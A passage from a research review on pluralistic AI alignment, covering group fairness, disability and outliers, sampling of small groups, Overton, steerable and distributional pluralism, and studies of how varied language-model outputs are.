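Brodkey and colleagues measure success by *distortion*, the average welfare a group would get from its best fixed mix of replies, divided by what it actually gets. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. The guaranteed upper limit on distortion can be much higher. If people who value one reply at the top of the scale and another at the bottom pick the better one 73% of the time, the limit is about 1.08, but if they pick it 99% of the time, it is about 2.3. People who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel, a weakness of comparisons also seen in the Pell Grant example. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite reply that the system is free to give,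 distortion approaches 1, so choosing the groups well matters as much as the algorithm. For a given accuracy, the total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so a 1% group requires a dataset ten times as large as a 10% group does.

### Whose ratings count

Most of these experiments used simulated people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the same replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (Both figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds and not points on the five-point scale.)

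Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than training on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings produced replies that scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than training on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between training on white and Black participants' ratings was similar. So it matters whose ratings a developer uses. It is harder to establish whether one group's ratings are better, because a single model, GPT-4o-mini, graded all the replies. Conservatives had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals had, and may mean something different by the term, so a lower grade could reflect that difference rather than a worse model.

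The method of handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect. An average of about three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The table shows how much toxicity fell under five such methods, compared with no training.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
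| One rating per reply, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a signal. Their results support the narrower conclusion that it helps to preserve how strongly the outvoted person objected, which averaging does and majority voting does not. Averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same mean as two ratings of 3. It also fits this explanation that five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The poor result for unanimous replies may be due to how few replies qualified.

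Toxicity is also a measure of safety, not of representation. The experiment gives developers a good reason not to discard minority ratings, but it doesn't show that the resulting models served the minority raters better.

The groups also had no single view to represent. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "conservative ratings" is therefore trained on the average ratings of people who often disagree with each other.

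### How small a group can be

The natural response is to use finer groups, such as older conservative women instead of conservatives. The arithmetic of sampling soon gets in the way. A survey of 2,000 people includes about 20 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If half of them answer yes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 28 to 72%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 280 members, which means a random survey of 28,000 people. Combining attributes uses up respondents even faster. Six age bands, two genders and five religions make 60 groups with an average of 33 people each, and adding ten regions leaves about three people in each.

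Small samples also produce apparent differences between groups that actually agree. Suppose that 100 groups of 20 respondents come from populations that all split evenly on a question. By chance, the group with the most yeses will typically have 15 or 16, and the group with the fewest will have 4 or 5. A model trained to match these figures would learn that two groups with identical opinions strongly disagree. Wu and Bodhwani call this amplifying stereotypes, and recommend that developers report the size of each group, compare coarse estimates with fine ones, and check the model on questions where groups are known to agree. Worst-group training is especially vulnerable because it focuses on the most extreme group, and among many small groups, the most extreme result is often due to chance.

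Statisticians stabilise small groups with *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall figure:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's figure} + (1-w) \times \text{overall figure}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the group's figure and $\tau$ is the typical true difference between a group and the population. Suppose 14 of 20 members say yes, the overall figure is 50%, and groups typically differ from it by 10 points. Then $w$ is about 0.44 and the estimate is 59%, rather than the 70% observed in the sample. This lowers the error across many groups, but with the same weight, a group whose members say yes 90% of the time would be estimated at about 68%. The correction for noise moves an unusual minority towards the average, which is what the minority objected to in the first place. Recruiting extra members of the group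 avoids this, if the researcher knows which group to look for and can find enough people.

### Disability and people without a group

One American in five is disabled, according to the US Census Bureau figure that Trewin (2018) cites in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. But there is no typical disabled person, because disabilities differ in kind and severity, change over time and occur in combination. Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, contrasts this variety with the problem of face-analysis software that had much higher error rates for Black women than for white men. IBM reduced that gap tenfold by balancing its training data, but nobody can balance a dataset across every form and degree of disability.

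Data cleaning can make AI systems less fair to people far from the average. A speaker at a workshop held by the web standards body W3C warned that developers may mistake unusual people's data for noise and remove it to improve performance. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) set out which kinds of AI system might fail people with which disabilities. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes their warning that disabled people "may be overlooked as outliers by current AI techniques" even when the training data includes them.

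There was little early evidence for such failures. Trewin had only anecdotal reports that speech recognisers did very badly with deaf speakers, and Guo and colleagues offered their list as hypotheses to test. The statistical argument is stronger. If one person in 100,000 speaks in a particular way, a perfectly representative dataset of a million speakers contains ten such people, who may not sound alike.

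Checking a system for fairness is difficult for the same reason. Trewin imagines 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, and software that picks 20 for interview after an online test. A common standard, *statistical parity*, requires the software to pick disabled applicants at the same rate as others, which here means picking one. Suppose five of the 50 use screen readers, which make the test slower, and the software treats slow responses as a lack of skill. It could reject all five and still meet the standard by picking a disabled applicant who doesn't use a screen reader. Removing disability from the data wouldn't help, since the response times would remain. Auditors also can't count on applicants to disclose a disability. In a field study that Trewin cites, mentioning a disability in a cover letter reduced positive replies from employers by 26%, even though the disability was unlikely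 to affect the work.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Canada, has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she describes the plotted answers as a "human starburst", with 80% of the points in the central 20% of the space and the other 20% scattered over the rest. The centre is therefore 16 times as dense as the periphery, so a system that learns from similar cases has far more of them to use for someone in the middle. Treviranus overstates the problem when she says that any statistical finding is accurate for the average person and wrong at the edges. A study can measure the edges well if it samples enough people there, though her claim fairly describes what happens when no study does.

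Treviranus also chaired the committee behind a voluntary Canadian standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The standard defines *statistical discrimination* as the harm statistical reasoning causes to people far from the average, and says that proportional representation in the data cannot correct it. One of its remedies is to give disabled people the right to choose an equitable alternative to statistical reasoning. It defines an equivalent alternative as one that is just as available, timely, cheap and convenient for them. This right protects people whose needs could not have been predicted from any dataset, but it costs more than software alone and works only if people know they can ask for an alternative.

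Trewin suggests separate models for recognisable groups, such as deaf speakers, and methods for detecting when a person is unlike the training data. Bennett (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, warns that tools for disabled people can benefit those who are otherwise privileged and harm those who are outliers in several ways at once. For example, a speech recogniser trained on deaf speakers of standard English could improve measured accuracy for "deaf users" and still work badly for a deaf immigrant.

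### Whether group labels average people away

Economists use "statistical discrimination" in an older sense, to mean judging a person by the average of a group. An employer does this by passing over an ambitious young woman because women her age leave their jobs more often, even if the figures are correct. Critics of group-based fairness say that it repeats the mistake on a smaller scale. Using twenty group averages still means judging people by an average, and few women or conservatives are typical of their group in every respect, just as no airman was average on all ten of Daniels's measurements. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups supports this objection.

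Wu and Bodhwani answer that labels should be used to define a population and audit a system's results, but not to assume what a member thinks. This distinction works well for measuring performance. An auditor can measure a speech recogniser's error rate for speakers with a particular accent without assuming anything about their opinions, and if the accent weren't labelled, nobody would notice that system A mishears 30% of their words. The distinction works less well for methods that choose replies by group membership, like that of Brodkey and colleagues, because a member with unusual tastes gets replies that suit the rest of the group.

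Another answer is to group people by what they choose instead of who they are, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. This puts people with similar tastes together whatever their background, but a cluster that predicts choices well may not match any real community. Its members don't know they belong to it, and nobody can represent it.

*Centering the Margins* (2023) divides people by their distance from the norm rather than by group membership. It uses outlier detection to find people who are unusual in the data, then compares how well toxic-comment detection software works for them and for everyone else. This revealed larger gaps in error than other ways of dividing the data, and it can pick up people in small, overlapping groups that an audit using single labels would miss. Hashimoto and colleagues' robust training method also needs no group labels, and it protects anyone with a high loss, including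 badly served members of a group that does well on average.

Methods that do without group labels can miss harm that falls on people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Hashimoto and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination. A bank that rejected many qualified Black applicants could pass a test limited to outliers, since those applicants might otherwise be typical.

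## Three ways an AI system can represent disagreement

A system that is equally accurate for every group still has to respond in some way when those groups disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the terms researchers usually use for the options. A model can set out all the reasonable views in one reply, take up a particular view on request, or give each answer as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences with a hypothetical city considering more car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

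### What each kind requires

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Questions with a verifiable answer fall outside the definition, so a model needn't offer several views on the capital of France. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to a question $x$, an Overton-pluralistic model $M$ gives all of them:

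$$M(x) = W(x).$$

In the city's case, the AI system would explain all three positions in one reply, however many people hold each. There is a separate dispute over who decides which views are reasonable.

Testing this takes two numbers. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, and $O_M$ the set of views in the reply. Wu and Bodhwani define

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

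A reply that presents broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and a total ban on private cars, which no resident supports, scores two-thirds on both measures. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for listing every position it could invent.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can faithfully take up a view when asked. Along with the question $x$, it receives an attribute $a$, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its reply $M(x, a)$ must be consistent with that attribute. For example, a user might ask it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. A faithful model would base its recommendation on that priority, even if most residents would weigh things differently.

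*Distributional pluralism* concerns many replies at once. Over repeated samples, the model gives each answer $y$ as often as the reference population does:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_H(y \mid x).$$

One way to test this is to measure the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers for the two sets to match. A model that splits 60%, 30% and 10% between the city's three options is 0.1 away from the residents, and one that always recommends broad expansion is 0.5 away.

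A model that passes one of these tests perfectly can fail another. The ideal Overton model covers all three views in every reply, but hardly any resident would answer that way. Replies from the ideal distributional model each give only one of the three views. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy every definition, though a chatbot could give an Overton reply by default and take a side when a user asks it to.

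### Changing the answer without getting it right

A model that changes its answer whenever a prompt names a group may be following a stereotype. To check, Wu and Bodhwani compare its answers with the group's own, both before and after the prompt names the group:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g).$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's default distribution of answers, $P_g$ is its distribution when the prompt names group $g$, $P_H^g$ is the distribution of the group's real answers, and $D$ is a distance such as total variation. A positive result means that naming the group moved the model's distribution closer to the group's.

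Suppose the city's residents with limited mobility split 20, 60 and 20% between the three options, with the 60% favoring expansion with exemptions. The model's default split is 50, 30 and 20%. When prompted to answer as one of these residents, it opposes any expansion 80% of the time and supports exemptions the other 20%. The prompt has moved 60% of the probability, but it has also doubled the model's distance from the real residents, from 0.3 to 0.6, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.3. A developer who checked only whether the prompt had an effect would wrongly conclude that the steering worked well.

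This test needs recorded answers from a group, and a value such as loyalty has no poll results. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the model to express a value at a chosen strength, then measures the strength of what it wrote. That strength is hard to measure. When several language models scored the same texts from −10 to 10, their scores had opposite signs for 48% of the texts, meaning that some scores marked a text as supporting the value and others marked it as opposing it. Ranking texts against each other cut this to 29%, which is still rough.

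Value profiles improved predictions of how people answer surveys. When Kim and colleagues steered the model Phi-4 with such profiles, its accuracy in the religion category rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, one of the largest gains. This improvement is stronger evidence of fidelity than another model's assessment of the text, because the predictions can be checked against people's actual answers.

### Whose answers the model should match

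Even a perfect match with a population can hide large errors about the people in it. If the population divides into separate groups, and group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of it, then

$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P_H(y \mid x, g).$$

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal groups with opposite leanings, in which a model that swaps the groups' rates still matches the total. Any other model whose two rates average 50% also matches it, with a total variation distance of zero.

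| Model | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Yes overall | Error in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 points |
| Flattens the difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| Exaggerates the difference | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20 points |
| Swaps the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |

Errors about small groups are easier to miss. If a group is a tenth of the population, a 60-point error in its rate doesn't change the total as long as the rate for everyone else is off by just under 7 points in the opposite direction.

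A claim that a model represents "the public" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies who the public is. The city could mean its residents, its voters, or everyone who uses its streets, including commuters from elsewhere, and these groups might give quite different answers. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same problem for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no obvious reference population. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) avoids part of this problem by collecting a sample of human responses, estimating the range they span, and checking which parts of that range a model's outputs reach, but this still requires choosing whom to sample.

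Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026. Only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination of the two, so there are 38 entries in total.

| | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
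| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The counts depend on the review's rules, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating them as a census. The empty steerable cell may be partly an artefact, since researchers who steer a model towards a general outlook often have no particular population in mind. The two empty Overton cells are harder to dismiss, and mean that no eligible study examined which views count as reasonable within a particular country or subgroup. A model could cover every view common nationally and still omit one that most members of a small religious community hold. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording both the views each group holds and those it considers defensible.

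### One user sees one draw

Distributional pluralism describes a model's answers across many conversations, but each user sees only their own. In the inequality survey, a model that sampled answers in proportion to how often respondents gave them would match a randomly chosen respondent 37.5% of the time. A model that always named the minimum wage would match 55% of the time.

One user in ten would hear that tax cuts are the best way to reduce inequality, without learning that the same model usually recommends something else. A user who asked twice would get two different recommendations 62.5% of the time. A user would have to ask about 14 times on average to see all four measures, which an Overton reply includes in a single answer.

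A chatbot that gives millions of people the same recommendation could push public opinion in one direction, which is the argument for sampling. An Overton reply also avoids this problem, and the information each user gets doesn't depend on luck. But it is prone to *false balance*, making a poorly supported view look as strong as a well supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models were bad at this. For the inequality question, the reply could include the four percentages. Sampling has no comparable fix for harmful views. A faithful model would express them as often as people do unless the developer first excluded them.

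Sampling works well when the user needs only one answer. Someone who wants a name for a story character gains little from a survey of possible names, and if a million users ask, it is better that they don't all get the same one. The model needs a wide range of good names, but it doesn't have to use each one as often as human authors do.

For other tasks, the choice depends on what the user is trying to do. A researcher piloting a survey needs distributional pluralism, because the survey measures what share of people hold each view. A resident who wants advice on the car-free streets would do better with an Overton reply, if there is room for one. A councillor preparing to debate an opponent needs steerable pluralism, and so does a user who wants help writing in their own voice. Sorensen and colleagues think distributional pluralism would be a mistake in customer support, where a company wants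 tight control over what the model tells people. Whichever of the three a model uses, the council still has to make the city's decision, because it can adopt only one plan for each street.

### How many views a reply covers

Training a model to be a good assistant may replace one kind of pluralism, in which replies differ from each other, with another, in which a single reply presents several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to a base model, Llama 2 7B, and to its chat version, and sampled five replies to each. The base model's replies mostly took one side or the other. The chat model's replies were much more alike, but most of them presented both sides. They averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

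On a second set of open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues found that information supplied only by the base model tended to be unhelpful. Replies can therefore become less varied without views disappearing. The evidence is limited to one family of older models, with GPT-4 as the judge. A reply also counted as presenting "both" sides if it argued for yes and for no, but many disputes have more than two positions.

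In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,208 Americans each answered three of 60 questions in their own words and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their perspective. They also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A reply counted as covering a group's view if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

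The eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six views and the models covered a little over two. Even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, coverage reached only 0.687. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Coverage can treat all views equally or weight them by how many people hold them. On gun control, the study found six views. A reply that represented only the people who wanted stricter laws (61%) and those with a mixed position (5%) would have an unweighted coverage of 0.33 and a weighted coverage of 0.66. The unweighted score protects small minorities by counting their views as much as any other, but it depends heavily on how finely researchers divide opinion, because splitting one omitted view into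 three lowers the score.

With groups weighted by size, the models averaged 0.48. They would have scored 0.524 by satisfying only the largest group on every question, so they often failed to represent the most common view too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because people who share a position can still disagree about whether a reply expresses it.

Human studies on this scale are expensive, so they also tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written answer and some of the participant's ratings of other replies, and it predicted the rest. The model ranking based on these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking based on human ratings. That is good enough to screen candidate models, but Wu and Bodhwani advise checking a language model's predictions against people's ratings,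 especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the model.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that a coverage score can only rise as a reply includes more views. In practice, each addition makes the reply longer, and may make it less acceptable to people on the other side. They measure approval instead. On an issue with two sides, let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of a reply $y$. They first set aside any reply that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. From the set $\mathcal{P}$ that remains, they choose

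$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|,$$

the reply that both sides approve of most nearly equally.

In a test covering 20 divisive issues, 7,434 Americans judged replies without knowing which model had written them or what instructions it had followed. The format that won most often had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these balanced replies differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of replies that argued only for their own side. People are apparently almost as satisfied when a reply includes their opponents' views, which removes one commercial reason for companies to build chatbots that flatter them.

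The reply that people approve of most may still not be the one that covers the most views. A two-paragraph reply on gun control might please both supporters and opponents of stricter laws while omitting most of the six views that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values instead of facts. For example, they would ask about support for a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

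*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) measures how many views a model covers by breaking real discussions into separate claims and counting how many appear in the model's open-ended reply. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed the user's belief. Benchmarks with neutral questions could therefore overestimate how many views users see in ordinary conversation, where people often make their opinions clear.

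### Training a model to cover more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model directly for covering a range of perspectives. The model answers a question with a list of perspectives and a summary. A second model compares the list with a set of reference perspectives and matches each item to at most one reference, so that the first model isn't rewarded twice for rewording a view. The reward is the sum of the share of references matched, the share of listed items that are distinct, and a small bonus for correct formatting.

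This worked well on very small models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.2 on an automated coverage test when the prompt asked for many perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without that request. Its accuracy was also 37.4% higher, in relative terms, than that of a 20-billion-parameter model nearly seven times its size.

The targets are a weakness of the method. A language model wrote the perspectives in the original dataset and people reviewed them, so the targets may omit views that the model didn't generate. The reward also measures coverage but not validity, so the model isn't penalized for including a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others on the list. However, Fu and colleagues report good results on the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from people's own answers, which makes it less likely that the model has only learned to imitate the dataset.

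### Training a model to match people's answers

Ordinary preference training pushes a model towards the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning counters this by changing the penalty term. Another approach is to train on data that shows how people vary. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, poems of a particular type and random draws from numerical distributions.

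Each training example is a task description followed by a series of outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to survey questions. The model predicts each output in turn, and the training loss is the logarithmic score on those outputs alone. When the model predicts the first answer, it has no information about the person, so it minimizes its expected loss by matching the distribution of answers in the population. By the tenth answer, it has nine earlier answers to use, and it minimizes its expected loss by shifting its probabilities towards what this person is likely to say. The same loss therefore trains both distributional and steerable pluralism.

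Sorensen, Newman and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to base models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on datasets they hadn't been trained on. In 21 comparisons of how closely a model's distribution matched the target, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, tied in 10 and lost in 1. This is a modest gain over the base models but a large one over the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

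The results for individuals show why accuracy alone is a poor test. Three versions of the model Gemma predicted the answers of World Values Survey respondents after seeing up to 21 of each person's other answers.

| Version of Gemma | Top guess correct | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed how often the model's top guess was right. It mainly made the model far too confident, so it gave very low probabilities to answers that many people chose.

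Spectrum Tuning also produced more variety. On 22 tasks with many valid answers that software could check, a version of Gemma trained this way gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. But it scored lower than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability and often ignored requirements such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single reply and matching a distribution may be fundamentally in tension, in which case developers would need a separate model for each.

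*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examined what else changes when a model learns to match people's answers. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on part of a set of 1,506 questions from US opinion surveys and tested it on the rest. Jo measured the results with the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes the order of the answers into account. On a four-step scale from "a top priority" to "should not be done", misplacing some probability by three steps adds three times as much to the distance as misplacing it by one.

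Training cut the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Raising the temperature reduced it only to 0.17, even with the best single setting for all questions. A higher temperature makes a model less extreme, but it can't change the order of the answers, so a model that is wrong about which answer is most popular stays wrong. Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other, and training on politics especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

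The side effects were harder to predict. After training on the opinion surveys, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge. Jo also trained a separate copy on *Family Feud*, a game show whose makers survey 100 people on questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). This copy did better on the test but lost much of its creative ability. It broke off about a third of its short stories early and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

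Jo thinks the model learned to stop early because the game show's answers are only a few words long. If so, the damage came from short training examples, not from matching human proportions. Adding longer texts, as Spectrum Tuning does with poems and written opinions, might prevent it, but Jo didn't test this. A model with one billion parameters may also be easier to damage than a larger one.

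## How much human variety current models reproduce

How much models need such training depends on how much variety they show without it. Published results seem to conflict, largely because researchers measure different things. Two replies can express the same idea in different words, or different ideas in the same style, and comparing their wording or ideas does not show whose values they favour. A similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as how similar people's answers to the same question are.

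### Fifty answers to the same request

The best-known evidence that models' replies lack variety comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for mottos and product descriptions, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. An *embedding model* then turned every reply into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow whose direction reflects the reply's content. The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

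Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

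These scores mix ideas with wording, and they have no human baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that competent writers' answers to the same question would also score higher than that, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The team found that pairs of replies to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when the two replies expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

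The table compares them with the pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported from a run with *min-p*, a sampling method meant to increase variety.

| Pairs of replies to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by clustering the embeddings | 61% | 32% |

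A score above 0.8 doesn't show that two replies share an idea, since 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs in general do so two to three times as often, so the replies do repeat some ideas. Some repetition is unavoidable in any large set of answers, including one written by people. Measuring how much is specific to AI would require human answers to the same requests.

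The similarity between models also needs a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 replies to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable and 1 if their replies did not overlap at all, so the models' replies overlap but still differ recognisably from one model to another.

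### Counting ideas

To measure ideas more directly, Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of replies and a weaver in 13.6%, and some replies made several comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had shared replies from 43 models with them, and in those a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So the two clusters were one dominant idea and many rare ones.

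This corrects the original description, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. If two users each put the question to one of the 15 models at random, both would get a river about 65% of the time. A useful summary is the *effective number* of answers,

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. It equals the number of answers when all are equally common, and it is lower when a few dominate. The four answers in the inequality survey have an effective number of 3.2. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage has one of 1.07. Among the 617 replies that settled on a single metaphor for time, the effective number was 1.86, lower than two equally common metaphors would give.

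Time was an unusually favourable example for the original claim, since responses about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They still reproduced the high similarity within each model, which averaged 0.805 across all 12 topics. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect persisted in a newer generation.

Schaeffer and colleagues disagree more sharply with Jiang and colleagues about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to change how they train models, because min-p left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, and that changing the prompt does increase it. When the models were told to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of how many directions the replies spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

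The gain in the variety of ideas was less clear. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies the labelling model could classify, but the share of replies it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

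*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does have a human baseline. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. Most models did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The difference remained after Wenger and Kenett controlled for the similarity of related models and for structural differences between human and AI answers. This is better evidence of a narrow range of ideas than the similarity scores alone, though it covers only a few kinds of test and models that are now old.

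AI-written survey answers can each cover several views and still be much alike, as with the chat model's replies that Lake and colleagues studied. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared AI-written and human answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The median AI answer mentioned four themes, and the median human answer mentioned one. But the AI answers were more similar to each other, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human answers. Length may partly explain this, since the AI answers were more than twice as long.

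### Which values the replies favour

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested which people a model's replies suit, which measuring similarity or counting ideas doesn't show. The study used nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people, and two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

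Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose a favourite among four replies. The researchers prepared three of the replies, one for each end of a scale and one balanced, and a Llama model wrote the fourth. Choosing the reply at one end scored 0, the balanced reply 0.5 and the reply at the other end 1. Each person's score was the average of their choices, excluding any of the Llama reply. Separately, 21 models answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further to one end than the balanced reply.

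People's scores centred on the balanced position, with many people in every combination of the two scales. When writing in English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their scores matched only 41% of people's. Even that figure overstates the match, because it counts everyone who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores, including people far more secular than any model.

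However, the comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. People chose among replies that the researchers had written to be far apart, while the models could write anything. People's scores were also noisy. About 70% of the requests concerned these two scales, so a typical score on one scale came from roughly seven choices. If everyone had the same tastes and picked at random among the three prepared replies, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would appear in every combination.

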